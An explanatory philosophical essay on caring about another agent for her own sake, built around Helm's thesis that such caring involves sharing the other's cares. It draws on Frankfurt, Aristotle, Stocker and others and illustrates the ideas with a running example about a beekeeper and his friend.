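# Caring about another agent for its own sake, and why it involves sharing that agent's cares

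## Caring about someone for her own sake: the question and its terms

Moral philosophers and philosophers of love and friendship study concern for another person for that person's own sake. Such concern distinguishes a friend from a flatterer, and philosophers use it to define broader concepts such as altruism and love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* defines an altruistic act as one motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. In the encyclopedia's entry on love, the philosopher Bennett Helm takes love of a wife, a child or a friend to be, roughly, caring about another "as the person she is, for her own sake". Both definitions depend on the phrase "for her sake", which is less clear than it looks.

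Jonas keeps bees. He reads about mites in the evenings, and it is bad for him when his colonies have a bad winter. Mara cares about Jonas, but bees bore her, and she would never have thought about them if she hadn't met him. This leaves open whether her concern is for Jonas himself. She may want him to be cheerful because they share an office, or because she thinks people in general should be happy and he happens to be nearby. What would have to be true of her for this to be concern for Jonas himself, and could she have that concern if the bees still didn't matter to her at all?

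People like Mara are common. Lopez-Cantero (2022), in *Non-harmonious love*, points out that many couples and friends care rather little about each other's main interests, and counts this against theories that love consists largely in sharing values. So any view that requires something of Mara regarding the bees must specify the requirement and allow for her boredom.

### Agents, cares, ends and well-being

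An agent, as the term is used here, is a being that acts because it cares about things. Helm's Big Questions Online essay *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* (2014) contrasts agents with two machines, a heat-seeking missile that veers left to reach its target and a chess computer that trades queens to win. Both machines have goals and in some sense register what will further them, but neither finds its goal worth pursuing. On Helm's view, dogs and cats do find their goals worth pursuing, because things can frighten, relieve or disappoint them, so they are agents and the machines are not. Other writers use the word more loosely, for anything that pursues a goal. The narrower sense is useful here because it requires that things matter to the agent, as Jonas's hives matter to him, and that is what raises the question.

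Caring about something is a lasting readiness to notice what happens to it, to feel accordingly and to act on its behalf. As Helm remarks in *Personal Love and Intimacy*, it is hard to believe that a man cares about having a clean house if he hardly ever notices the dirt. Jonas may forget the hives during a week of flu and still care about them, but he would not care about them if he never wondered how they were doing, whatever he told people.

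A care therefore outlasts any particular feeling. Jonas's fear of a late frost is gone by morning, but he has cared about the colonies for years, including while he slept. In *Five Theses About Caring*, Smuts argues that caring is not an emotion, that it does not reduce to belief or desire, and that some animals are capable of it. Helm has a more detailed theory, on which caring consists in a rationally connected pattern of emotions, but the plain definition does not depend on it.

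People want some things as means and others for their own sake. Jonas wants sugar syrup only as a means of feeding his bee colonies in autumn. He wants the colonies to thrive for its own sake. He sells a few jars of honey, but would keep bees even if the honey lost him money. Concern for a person can be of either kind. If Mara wants Jonas to be well only because he is bad company when he's miserable, her concern is instrumental. It is non-instrumental if it doesn't depend on what she gets from his being well.

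Non-instrumental concern can be mixed with self-interest, and it need not involve sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who slows down where children are playing, partly for their sake and partly to avoid prosecution. Her caution is still altruistic. Someone too ill to use a theatre ticket who calls the box office so that another person can have it acts from pure altruism and gives up nothing. So Mara can enjoy Jonas's company and eat his honey and still care about him for his sake.

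Someone's ends are also easy to confuse with his well-being. His ends are what he has set himself to pursue, whether or not pursuing them benefits him, and his well-being is how well things go for him. Jonas might go bankrupt pursuing beekeeping, and an old friend's return might do him good even though he never sought it.

The parts of a person's well-being differ from the means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with breakfast, which consists of cereal, juice and coffee and requires spoons, glasses and mugs. Jonas's veil and smoker are means, like the spoons. Whether beekeeping is a part of his well-being or another means to it depends on the right theory of well-being, and Jonas's own opinion may not settle the question. The same entry describes a woman absorbed in philosophy who says she studies it because the problems are deep, and who would find it odd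 to hear her studies called a component of her own good. Her friends may think they are one, and may be right. If they help her with her studies simply for her sake, they act altruistically, even though she does not do philosophy for her own sake. Jonas could similarly say that he keeps bees for the bees' sake.

### The thesis

The claim to test is that caring about an agent as an agent partly consists in sharing his cares for his sake.

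A person shares another's care when she is disposed, for his sake, to attend, feel and act with regard to what he cares about. Mara can share a care for the hives in this way without liking bees. She notices when a cold April follows a warm March and thinks of the hives. She is glad when he reports that all four colonies have come through the winter, and she will hold the ladder when a swarm settles in the neighbour's pear tree.

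The words "as an agent" limit the claim. Suppose Mara wants Jonas warm, fed and out of hospital, but regards everything he cares about as a harmless fuss. She is concerned for him, possibly for his sake, but much as one might be concerned for a well-loved houseplant. Under the thesis, this is concern, but not concern for Jonas as a being to whom things matter.

If caring about someone "as an agent" simply meant caring with attention to what he cares about, the thesis would be trivial, because it would be true by definition. To make it substantive, one must first describe what it is to care about a being to whom things matter, and then show that sharing his cares follows. Helm tries to show this, starting from the idea that how we understand a thing determines what we count as its going well.

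"In part" leaves room for the rest of Mara's concern, which may include Jonas's loneliness or a cough he ignores. "For his sake" means that Mara worries about the hives because she cares about Jonas and he cares about them. If he gave them up without regret and took up the cello, she would lose that reason to worry about the hives and gain some reason to care about his cello playing. A fellow beekeeper who worried about the same hives out of love for bees would not be sharing Jonas's care in this sense, even if the two men felt the same way about them.

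If Mara shares Jonas's care for his hives, she does not value them merely as a means to his contentment. Suppose the colonies die and someone offers Jonas a pill that will stop him minding. If Mara wanted only his contentment, the pill would do as well as living bees. If she shares his care, something has gone wrong that the pill does not put right. Helm's own example is marriage to a piper. He is proud when his wife wins a bagpipe competition, and he values her piping for her sake, as part of the life she finds worth living. He has no wish to make piping part of his own life ("heaven forbid!"). The example concerns love, which on his account goes deeper than caring because it responds to what the other person values as part of who she is. Mara's case requires only the more general relation of caring.

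The thesis is about what caring is, not about whether people who are fond of each other tend to pick up each other's hobbies, so a survey of couples would not settle it. It would count against the thesis to find even one clear case of someone who cares about another agent as an agent, for his sake, but has no disposition at all to attend, feel or act with regard to what that agent cares about.

### What the thesis does not require

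Sharing Jonas's care does not require Mara to feel what he feels. Suppose she reads that a farmer will spray the neighbouring field on Thursday, before Jonas has heard of it. Her worry is a way of sharing his care, although he is not yet worried himself. Helm makes the same point about being anxious on a spouse's behalf before she has seen the threat, and says that sharing of this kind is more than having "sympathetic echoes" of emotions the other person already has. Mara might also feel what Jonas feels without sharing his care, for example if she caught his gloom at breakfast and wanted only to leave the room. Sharing the care still requires some feeling, though. On the definition above, someone who was never moved at all by what happened to the hives would not be sharing the care, even if she did all the lifting.

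Mara also need not adopt Jonas's interests as her own, though some philosophers have thought that love, at least, involves this. Harry Frankfurt held that a lover identifies with what he loves, so that its interests become his and he gains by its successes and loses by its failures. He also granted that two people's interests can never be entirely the same. Lopez-Cantero compares this view with Helm's, using the case of Aby, a lifelong Manchester United supporter, and her partner Adam, who is happy when the club wins. On Helm's account, Adam is happy because the club is one of the things that make Aby's life worth living, and it need not have become one of the things that make his own life worth living. Stonestreet, reviewing *Love, Friendship, & the Self*, makes much the same point about a husband who takes pride in his baking. His wife can value the baking for his sake without its becoming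 one of her own values.

The difference matters because the stronger claim, that love requires identification, has its own critics. *Love and Identification with the Beloved* (Whiting 2025) challenges Frankfurt's version of that claim, drawing on accounts in Aristotle and Iris Murdoch that treat love as concern for another as someone distinct from oneself. One could accept all of this and still hold that Mara must share Jonas's cares, provided she shares them as his.

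Finally, Mara does not have to do whatever Jonas wants. Many of his wants are not cares, such as wanting a third coffee or wanting her to tell his sister that he is out. She may not have to share even a real care. Athanassoulis, in a review of *Love, Friendship & the Self*, reports that in Helm's account concern for the person's well-being governs the sharing, so there is no requirement to share a care that damages him. Mara may also think that Jonas is wrong about something and say so. But if the thesis is right, she cannot treat the fact that he cares about something as generally irrelevant. Doing what he wants is also poor evidence of caring, since someone paid to help would lift the same boxes.

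### Where the thesis comes from

Helm set out the thesis in three works, the first of which was *Action for the Sake of ...* (2002), a paper in *Analyse & Kritik*. In it, Helm aimed to explain actions people take for the sake of others without reducing those actions to self-interest. Helm argued that when we care about another agent, our emotions and desires regarding that agent must be sensitive to the agent's cares, "so that one comes to share her cares".

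The second work, *Plural Agents* (*Noûs*, 2008), moves from one individual's caring about another to groups. When the members' emotions connect in the right way, the group itself can have cares and act on them, and Helm calls such a group a plural agent. The fullest version is the book *Love, Friendship, and the Self* (2010), which adds an account of love and treats friendship as a form of plural agency. All three works build on the theory of emotion in an earlier book, *Emotional Reason* (2001).

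### Three questions to keep apart

The thesis is an account of what concern for another's sake is. Whether anyone has such concern, and whether anyone ought to have it, are separate questions that it does not answer.

Psychological egoists hold that nobody cares about another person for her own sake, because self-interest ultimately motivates everything people do. On their view, when Mara helps Jonas, she is after something for herself. But even an egoist needs some idea of what Mara would be like if she did care about Jonas for his sake, or there would be nothing definite to deny. The thesis that such caring involves sharing the other person's cares could be true even if egoism were true, but it would then describe something that never happens. It would lose most of its interest, which is reason enough to ask whether egoism is right.

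Whether Mara ought to care about Jonas is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a man who returns a borrowed book because he promised to with a man who gives someone a book because she will enjoy it. The first man's motive is moral but not altruistic. Mara might likewise help with the hives only because she said she would. Nor does an altruistic motive make an act right, since she might mean well but leave a lid off and chill the brood.

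The account of what caring is does include one "ought". Helm writes that if he is proud of his wife's piping, he ought also to share her anxiety about it. This "ought" is a demand for consistency. A person who dreads that his talk will go badly, then feels no relief when it goes well, is inconsistent in the same way. If Mara is delighted that the colonies survived one winter but unmoved when the next one kills them, she may have wronged nobody, but it is harder to say that she ever shared Jonas's care.

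## What it is to care about anything

Helm's argument that Mara must share Jonas's cares rests on a general theory of caring, which covers talks, houses and water pitchers as well as people. Helm's central term is import. A thing has import for an agent when it is worthy of that agent's attention and action, in the strict sense that they are required and not merely a good idea. If the agent regularly fails to attend to the thing or act for it, we stop believing that it has import for him, as with the man who hardly ever notices the dirt in his house.

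Import is relative to the agent. Jonas's hives have import for him and perhaps none for his neighbour. But a thing does not have import for Jonas just because he thinks it does, or even because he attends to it and acts on its behalf. He can be right or wrong about what has import for him. Helm therefore needs to explain what makes Jonas right or wrong, and he looks for the explanation in how a person's emotions bear on one another.

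### Target, formal object and focus

Suppose someone interrupts Helm's talk and makes him angry. The target of his anger is the person he is angry at, the interrupter. Its formal object is the kind of evaluation that makes it anger and not some other emotion, roughly that the target is offensive. When he is afraid of a dog, the target is the dog and the formal object is roughly that it is dangerous.

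Neither of these explains why he finds the interrupter offensive, since people often speak out of turn without angering anyone. He does so because the talk matters to him and the interruption has damaged it. Helm calls this background object, here the talk, the focus of the emotion. The angry person need not be looking at it or thinking about it. Lopez-Cantero repeats another of Helm's examples, in which a gardener is angry at the rabbits (the target) for eating the tomatoes (the focus).

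An emotion can therefore be unwarranted in two ways. In the handbook chapter *Emotions and Motivation*, Helm gives the example of his anger at his children for tracking mud into the house. The anger would be unwarranted if a clean house did not matter to him, because the anger's focus would have no import. It would also be unwarranted if the house did matter but someone else had brought in the mud, because the children would not have harmed it.

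### How one emotion commits a person to others

If a man fears that his talk will go badly, then to be consistent he must be relieved if it goes well and disappointed if it doesn't. But he could be angry at someone who interrupts him and not at a child who has just broken his window, or the other way round, and nobody would think him odd. The fear, relief and disappointment all have the talk as their focus, whereas the two angers have different focuses.

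According to Helm, to feel an emotion is to commit oneself to the import of its focus. Being afraid for the talk is a way of taking the talk to matter, and if it matters on Monday, it still matters on Tuesday when it is over. The commitment also covers situations that never arise. Even if nobody interrupts the talk, it must be true that an interruption would have angered the man. The commitment also rules out some feelings. A father who is angry about the mud should not be upset when his children pick up their toys unprompted.

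The same commitment covers desires. If Helm fears that the children will bring in more mud, he ought to want to prevent it, and so to talk to them or buy a doormat. The commitment also covers judgments about what is good or bad, at least in creatures that can make them. Helm imagines that his daughter has to present her science project to the whole school. She is frightened, but after thinking it over she decides that it is an exciting chance to learn. Her fear ought then to change. Sometimes the judgment should change instead. If someone walking down an unfamiliar street late at night tells himself that he is perfectly safe but stays afraid, his fear may be a sign that he is fooling himself.

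Caring about something requires a pattern of emotions, desires and judgments that focus on it, and we must be able to expect the pattern to continue. A single emotion is not enough, because anyone can feel a stray pang about something that doesn't matter to him. A person with such a pattern will typically respond when the thing does well or badly and will be ready to act for it, as import requires. His earlier feelings also commit him to the later ones, so an isolated failure to respond is a small failure of rationality, though it does not destroy the pattern. Helm concludes that for something to have import for someone just is for it to be the focus of such a pattern.

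Jonas dreads a late frost, is relieved when the bees fly again, resents the farmer's spraying and wants better insulation for the hives. On Helm's account, his caring about the bees is the pattern these feelings belong to, rather than something separate that explains why he has them.

The pattern of emotions has to depend on what happens to the thing, so a tendency to feel good around it is not enough. Jesse Prinz, a philosopher of emotion, describes liking something as a disposition to feel joy or other positive feelings when encountering it. Helm objects that an owner may encounter a prized Ming vase as it shatters on the floor. We cannot tell what the owner ought to feel without knowing what has happened to the vase.

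Even if these feelings go together, consistency may not be what connects them. A talk at risk is a reason for fear, and one that has gone well is a reason for relief. Someone who kept the talk in mind and responded to each reason would show Helm's pattern without meeting any requirement that one feeling follow another. Helm needs the requirement because he explains import by the pattern, so he cannot take the reasons as given. The dispute matters less for recognising a care in practice, since on either explanation a person who cares has feelings that respond to how one thing fares.

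### Caring about something as something

To know whether a thing is doing well, one has to know what counts as doing well for a thing of that kind. Helm's example is his favourite water pitcher. Suppose he cares about it as a tool, because it is the right size, pours well and balances nicely around the handle. If a guest swings it about carelessly, Helm is afraid that it will hit the counter and damage the spout, but a scratch in the finish doesn't trouble him. If he instead cares about it as a work of art, for its proportions, colour and etched design, a scratch is serious, while a loose handle or even a leak may not concern him so long as the pitcher looks the same.

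The pitcher is the same in both cases, but Helm understands it as a different kind of thing in each. How he understands it determines what counts as its well-being, a term he applies even to pitchers, and its well-being determines which emotions are called for. He concludes that "caring is always caring about something as something".

The owner need not have put this understanding into words. It may show only in what upsets him and what doesn't, and he can be mistaken about it. A man who thinks he loves his pitcher for its beauty may find that he doesn't mind dents and tarnish, and have to admit that he cares about it only as a tool. Helm compares this understanding to the grasp of numbers people show when they give correct change, though few of them could say what a number is.

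Caring about the pitcher as a tool also differs from wanting some good tool or other. Helm cares about this pitcher if he would be sorry to lose it even with an exact duplicate in the cupboard, but not if he would be just as content with any pitcher that poured as well. Describing the pitcher as a "tool" or a "work of art" specifies what it is for this pitcher to do well, but leaves open whether another could take its place.

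The same goes for hives. Someone who cared about them only as a source of honey might not mind if a colony died after the harvest, if a new one was cheap in spring. Jonas would mind, because he cares about them as living colonies. People can be understood in more ways than pitchers or hives can. Mara might care about Jonas as a colleague, as a body in need of food and warmth, or as a being to whom things matter, and different things would make her glad or worried in each case.

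### The man who never notices the dirt

The theory has rivals, and they can be compared using the case of a man who sincerely says he cares about having a clean house but never notices when it is dirty. On Helm's account, he almost certainly doesn't care. His statement counts for something, since judgments are part of the pattern, but it commits him to feelings and actions that never come. At best, his judgment and his emotions conflict so much that there is no clear fact about what matters to him.

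Caring about something does not seem to be the same as wanting it very much, which is the simplest rival view. On that view, the man may care a great deal, whatever he notices. He might, for example, spend a fifth of his salary on a cleaner. But Sripada's paper on moral responsibility, *Self-expression* (2015), discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it in vain. The addict's strongest desire is for the drug, but it would be strange to conclude that he cares most about the drug. Wanting something for its own sake is not enough either. Quinn's review of *The Reasons of Love* reports that Frankfurt sometimes wants an ice cream cone simply for the pleasure of eating it, without caring about eating it.

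The money spent on the cleaner is still evidence that the man cares about something, though perhaps not cleanliness. Sripada describes a man with a puritanical upbringing who believes he cares about sexual propriety but may really care about pleasing his family and his church. The man with the cleaner may similarly care about what his visitors think. We could find out by asking whether he would still want the cleaner if nobody ever visited.

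Frankfurt himself holds that caring requires a person to take a stand on his desires. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that human beings can step back from their mental states and form attitudes towards them, including desires about which desires to have, which philosophers call higher-order desires. A person may accept a desire as his own, which Frankfurt calls identifying with it, or he may disown it. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden impulse to kill his beloved son. The impulse is real, but he rejects it wholeheartedly, so he doesn't really want to do it and the impulse gives him no reason to act. To care about something is to be committed to one's desire for it. In a later passage that Sripada quotes, Frankfurt writes that when we care about a thing "we want to go on wanting it". We feel that we have lapsed if we neglect the desire, and we try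 to revive it if it fades.

On this view, the man with the dirty house could still care about cleanliness. He would have to want a clean house, stand behind that desire, and be dismayed when a friend pointed out the state of the kitchen. He might put a reminder on the fridge. If he only shrugged, Frankfurt would agree with Helm that he doesn't care. Frankfurt is even closer to Helm in an older passage that Lopez-Cantero quotes. There he says that a person who cares about something gives particular attention to whatever concerns it, which a man who never noticed dirt would not do.

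But Frankfurt and Helm still differ over what caring consists in. Frankfurt thinks it is a commitment of the will, while Helm thinks there is no commitment apart from the pattern of feeling, judging and acting. A man might want a clean house, and want to go on wanting it, but feel nothing if he came home and found it filthy. He has the higher-order desire, but it is hard to say that he cares. If he doesn't, higher-order desire is not sufficient for caring.

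In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Jaworska argues that reflection isn't necessary for caring either. Frankfurt regards small children and animals as "wantonly unreflective", moved by whichever impulse is strongest, which implies that they do not care about anything. Jaworska replies that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care without reflecting. Sripada adapts one of her examples, in which a young child comforts a crying parent. The child surely cares, though she has not considered whether she endorses her wish to help.

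Jaworska treats caring as a structure of emotions that requires neither reflection nor evaluation. Helm agrees about reflection, since he thinks dogs and cats care about things, but not about evaluation. In his view, to feel any emotion is to evaluate its target. To fear a dog, for example, is to evaluate it as dangerous. Both philosophers would deny that a man cares about a clean house if he says he does but never responds to dirt. His claim matters more for Helm, who takes a sincere judgment to be a commitment, which this man is failing to keep. If caring is independent of evaluation, his words are only evidence about his feelings, and in this case they are poor evidence.

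The example of the child is a good reason to prefer an account based on emotions to Frankfurt's. It does not settle whether Helm's or Jaworska's account is better, because it is unclear how much evaluation a small child's distress involves.

### Is the theory circular?

Helm holds that emotions both respond to import and constitute it. Someone's anger about mud in the house is warranted only if a clean house has import for them. But a clean house has import for them only because it is the focus of a pattern of emotions that includes this anger, so the emotions appear to supply the standard by which we judge them.

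The worry is sharper for philosophers who sort mental states by "direction of fit". We should change a belief to match the world, whereas we satisfy a desire by changing the world to match it. On this view, emotions resemble beliefs if they detect import and desires if they create it, but they cannot do both. Helm replies that this is a false choice. On his account, neither import nor emotion comes first. They "emerge together as a holistic package", and no part of it is intelligible without the rest. He grants that this is circular but denies that the circularity is a fault. In his summary of *Emotional Reason*, the same idea is meant to explain how people can both invent and discover what is valuable in their lives.

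The reply is more convincing if one distinguishes a single emotion from the whole pattern, because a single emotion does not make itself correct. Language offers a parallel, though Helm does not draw it. A speaker can misuse a word even if only general usage fixes its meaning. Similarly, a burst of anger can be mistaken because the person's other emotions do not support it. If Helm shouted about the mud but otherwise never thought about the floor, his anger would be a commitment to something that had no import for him.

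This standard can't be used to show that a person's whole pattern is mistaken, because the pattern determines what he cares about. Helm treats whether those things ought to matter to him as a separate question. The theory so far allows that a person might care deeply about something worthless. It also doesn't explain caring in terms that are independent of mattering. But we can still use it to work out who cares about what, by asking what someone feels before the talk, what he feels afterwards, and what he does in between.

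### People whose emotions are flat

A woman whose depression has left her feeling almost nothing may still visit her father every Sunday, notice that he has lost weight, and argue with his doctor about it. She seems to care about him, which is hard to explain if caring is largely a pattern of emotions.

Part of the answer is that the pattern also includes desires and judgments, and hers fit it. Helm also allows for isolated lapses, but this helps less because her lapses are not isolated. He also writes that it is hard to make sense of someone as caring about a thing if, "no matter what", she does not respond emotionally when it fares well or badly.

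Sripada's account of caring suggests a better answer. On this account, a care disposes a person to act on behalf of the thing for its own sake, to want to go on caring about it, to judge it good, and to have emotions that depend on how it fares. A disposition can exist without ever showing itself, just as a poison is still a poison when an antidote saves the person who swallowed it. So the woman may still be disposed to have these emotions about her father, while depression blocks them. This explanation would be reasonable if she worried about him before she fell ill, and if she now feels just as little about everything else she used to care about.

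Helm could accept most of this. His pattern already includes what a person would feel in circumstances that never arise, which may include her being well. Her past fears and joys about her father also still commit her to new ones, so it would make sense for her to say that she ought to be worried but isn't.

The man with the dirty house cannot use this defence so easily. If a scratch on his car ruins his afternoon, nothing is blocking his emotions in general, and they just don't concern the house.

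A harder case is someone who has looked after her father for years with the same steady attention, but has never been disposed to feel anything about him or anyone else. We can't appeal to an earlier pattern of feeling or to an illness that might lift. Helm would have to say that she does not care about her father, however well she treats him, and Sripada's account implies the same if she really lacks the disposition to feel. Many people will find that too harsh. We could instead say that attention, judgment and action are enough for caring when they are reliable enough, but this would contradict Helm's view that emotion is essential to it. Only extreme cases raise this problem, since most people we call unemotional are still frightened when the hospital calls.

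## Incidental, instrumental and impersonal concern

Mara may worry when Jonas is ill, feel relieved when he recovers and nag him to see a dentist, all without caring about him for his own sake. Her feelings could form the kind of steady pattern Helm describes and still depend on something other than Jonas. This can happen in three main ways. We can test for each by asking what would happen to her concern if one thing about the situation changed.

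### Three definitions and their tests

Mara's concern is instrumental if she wants Jonas to be well only as a means to something else, such as the lift he gives her to work, which spares her an hour on the bus. Suppose an equally punctual neighbour offers to drive her instead. If she would then stop minding whether Jonas was well, her concern was instrumental.

Concern for someone is incidental when one cares about him only because he happens to have a feature, or belong to something, that one cares about. Mara, for example, is devoted to the village where she grew up and believes that Jonas comes from there too. She is pleased when he gets a promotion, as she is whenever anyone from the village does well. She isn't using him for anything, but if he turned out to come from another village with the same name, she would lose interest in his career.

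Impersonal concern is concern that good be done or that well-being exist, with no particular agent as its object. For example, Mara might want as much happiness in the world as possible, and cheer Jonas up because he sits at the next desk. Jonas then has a miserable year, while a stranger in another city gains as much happiness as Jonas loses. If Mara thinks the stranger's gain fully makes up for Jonas's loss and leaves nothing to be sorry about, her concern was impersonal.

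The relevant fact is what Mara would regret, which may differ from whom she would help. If Jonas and a stranger were both hurt and an ambulance had room for only one, Mara might think it should take the stranger, whose injuries were worse, and still be frightened for Jonas.

Imagining a replacement doesn't always work. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, describes Candace, who loses a ring that her partner's grandmother gave her partner. Candace values the ring only for her partner's sake, but no other ring will do, because only this one connects her partner with the past. Mara would be in a similar position if her elderly father had taken a liking to Jonas and would play chess with nobody else. Nobody else could be equally useful, so we would have to imagine the father giving up chess instead.

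Tenen also points out that people can value a thing for its own sake and still accept a replacement. Some consequentialists, for example, think that a pleasure is good for its own sake but that another just like it would be as good. Tenen proposes that to value something for the sake of something else is to take on reasons concerning it because one wants it to contribute to that other thing. Imagining a new driver is only a way of finding out whether Mara's reasons come from such a want.

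### Aristotle on useful and pleasant friends

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes friendships based on utility, on pleasure and on good character. In the first kind, people love a man for some good they get from him. In the second, they love a man, such as a witty one, because they enjoy his company. Neither kind of friend loves him "as being the man he is", so Aristotle calls these friendships incidental. He uses the word broadly enough to cover what this report calls instrumental concern. He expects such friendships to end when the use or the pleasure does, and he observes that young people often fall in and out of love within a single day.

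But Aristotle also writes, earlier in the same book, that we ought to wish a friend good for the friend's own sake. He contrasts this with wine, which it would be ridiculous to wish well. At most we wish that it will keep, so that we can have it ourselves. If every friendship involves wishing the friend well for his own sake, then so do friendships based on usefulness, even though these friends supposedly love each other for what they get. *Friendship*, Helm's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes this tension and reports that most contemporary accounts leave such friendships out.

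According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friendship*, John Cooper argues that friends who are useful to each other can wish each other well for their own sakes. When Aristotle says that they do so "because" they are useful, Cooper takes him to be naming the cause of their goodwill. After two years of lifts from Jonas, Mara may have come to wish him well because he has been kind to her, and she need not be hoping for more lifts.

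Kim, in *Is Aristotelian Friendship Disinterested?*, replies that this goodwill is weak. Aristotle's example is the goodwill that people suddenly feel towards contestants but wouldn't go to any trouble for. This is a fair point about Aristotle, but Cooper's distinction still holds. If Mara would lend Jonas money after he had lost his driving licence, her goodwill is stronger than a spectator's, and his past usefulness explains only how it arose.

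Friendships based on good character could also end when someone loses a feature, since Aristotle says that they last only as long as the friends are good. Kim argues that when Aristotle speaks of loving a friend "for himself", he means loving him for his virtue, which the friend can lose while remaining the same individual. Hildebrand (2025), in *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship*, reports Kieran Setiya's related complaint that Aristotle's view is too meritocratic. Setiya thinks we should love a friend as a particular person who may outlast any of his traits.

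This relies too heavily on the test. If Jonas became a murderer and Mara stopped caring about him, it would not follow that she had only ever cared about his not being a murderer. Caring about someone can depend on a feature of theirs without that feature being what one cares about. We learn more by imagining that Jonas lost a minor feature, such as coming from the right village, than by imagining a change that would leave little of the man she knew.

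### Living well as a reason for friendship

Aristotle holds that a person's own happiness, in the sense of living well, is the ultimate end of everything she pursues. Philosophers call such views eudaimonist. If Mara cares about Jonas ultimately so that she herself will live well, even the best friendship seems instrumental.

Kim thinks that this is close to what Aristotle believed. The main evidence is a passage about childhood friends, one of whom grows into an excellent man while the other still thinks like a child. Aristotle expects the friendship to end, because the two no longer enjoy the same things and cannot share a life. Kim reasons that if Aristotle cared about the other man's virtuous activity for its own sake, he should tell the better man to stay and help his friend improve. Kim concludes that the friend's virtue matters because it adds to one's own virtuous activity, much as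 a top tennis player needs partners good enough to play with. Many scholars accept that, for Aristotle, a person's own happiness justifies her friendships, but deny that it is her motive for them. Kim doubts that anyone could end a friendship on these grounds without being aware of them.

But people's reasons for ending a relationship can differ from their reasons for caring about each other during it. A woman may leave her husband because she is unhappy and still want his operation to go well for his sake. The passage about childhood friends is better evidence of why Aristotle thought friends should share a life than of why they wish each other well while they share it.

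In *For the Sake of the Friendship*, Metz (2010) objects to eudaimonism. If the only basic reason to help someone is that it makes the helper a better person, nothing about the person in need is part of the reason. Eudaimonists usually add that we should help others for their own sake. Metz calls this combination incoherent, because the helper can then become good only by falsely believing that other people give her a reason to help them.

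A eudaimonist could answer that there is more than one basic reason. On Kim's account, Aristotle thinks that virtue is valuable both for its own sake and for the sake of happiness, and a friend might matter in both ways. Caring about Jonas for his sake may also be part of Mara's living well, as juice is part of breakfast, and not a means to it. She could not get that part of a good life by using him. This would explain how caring about him can be good for her without being instrumental. But Metz's objection still applies if the good it does her is her only reason for caring.

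### Wanting someone's good without caring about him

Mara might want Jonas's good for its own sake, not as a means to anything else, without wanting it for his sake. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) distinguishes these desires by their objects. Both have the person's good as their direct object, but a desire that comes from caring about the person also has that person as its indirect object.

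Darwall uses John Stuart Mill's explanation of why people want money for its own sake to show that the direct object can occur without the indirect one. People associate money with the things they want until they want the money even when it is no use to them. Suppose a manager once paid Mara a bonus for every month Jonas was happy at work. The bonus ended years ago, but she still wants him to be happy and can't say why. Another of Darwall's examples is a man who insists on ironed shirts. Mara may have no more concern for Jonas than that man has for the shirts.

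None of the three tests would detect this. Mara gets nothing from Jonas, and she would not accept a happy stranger in exchange, because she has become fixed on Jonas's happiness in particular. Darwall looks instead at what she feels when he is miserable. An unfulfilled wish would explain disappointment or frustration, but not sadness on his behalf. In Helm's terms, the focus of her frustration is a state of affairs, while the focus of sadness on his behalf is Jonas. Darwall adds that we often explain why someone wants another person's good by saying that she cares about him, but we never explain the caring by the wanting. He then defines well-being in terms of this kind of care.

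Sadness on someone's behalf seems to involve more than the failure of a very strong wish. A football fan can want a win more strongly than most people want anything for a colleague, yet when his team loses, he isn't sad on the scoreline's behalf.

### The hospital visitor

Michael Stocker gave the best-known example of a kindness not done for the recipient's sake in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976). You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. You thank him warmly for travelling across town, and he protests that he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it. He came because he thought it his duty, perhaps as a fellow Christian or Communist, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and nobody "easier to cheer up".

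Each of these reasons falls short of concern for you in a different way. If Smith came because nobody needed a visit more, his concern was impersonal, and he would have sat with the man in the next bed if that man had needed one more. If he came because you are a fellow Communist, his concern was incidental and might end if you left the party. And if he came only because duty required it, he may not have been concerned about anyone's well-being. In each case, you have less reason to feel cheered than you did before he explained himself.

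Stocker later concluded more broadly, in a passage Hildebrand quotes, that someone who acts to preserve a friendship, or because friendship requires it, is not thereby acting out of concern for the friend. Hildebrand thinks this division is too sharp. A person may not feel moved to visit a sick friend, but go anyway because he has vowed to stick by his friends, and expect the feeling to come back. That seems right about people who usually have the feeling. Smith's visit is disappointing because, as far as you can tell, he has only a sense of duty.

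### Whether impersonal value can explain special concern

Some moral theories require everyone to have something like Smith's outlook. Classical act consequentialism holds that we should always bring about the best outcome, judged from no particular person's point of view. According to *Value and Friendship* (2014), critics object that such theories fail to capture the value of our special attachments to friends. One possible reply is that these attachments are among the things that make outcomes good. Löschke's *The Value of Caring* (2017) examines Barry Maguire's version of this reply.

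In Maguire's example, Angela's and Becca's mothers are stuck in a burning building. There is only one oxygen mask, which Becca is holding, so only one daughter can save her mother. Angela's mother does a great deal for other people and Becca's mother is rather self-centred, so it would be slightly better, impersonally, for Angela's mother to survive. Most people still think Becca should save her own mother.

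Maguire tries to explain this using only value that is the same from everyone's point of view. He argues that it is good that Becca cares about her mother's survival, and that the value of her caring strengthens her reason to save her. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the survival of Angela's mother is worth 10, the survival of Becca's mother is worth 9, and a daughter's caring about her mother's survival is worth 2. Becca then compares 9 + 2 = 11 with 10, and saves her own mother.

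Löschke replies that Angela cares about her mother too, and that her caring is worth just as much. So Becca should compare 11 with 12 (10 + 2), and should hand over the mask. Even if the values don't simply add up, Maguire has to explain why the value of Becca's caring affects Becca's reasons and the value of Angela's caring does not.

In earlier work, Maguire suggested that the difference is that nobody can have anyone else's attitudes. Löschke compares this with pain. Only I can feel my pain, but it gives other people a reason to relieve it too. Maguire could instead say that Becca's actual caring strengthens her reason, however valuable that caring is. But then people who cared about silly or evil outcomes would have more reason to bring them about, and Becca would have no special reason to save her mother if she didn't care about her.

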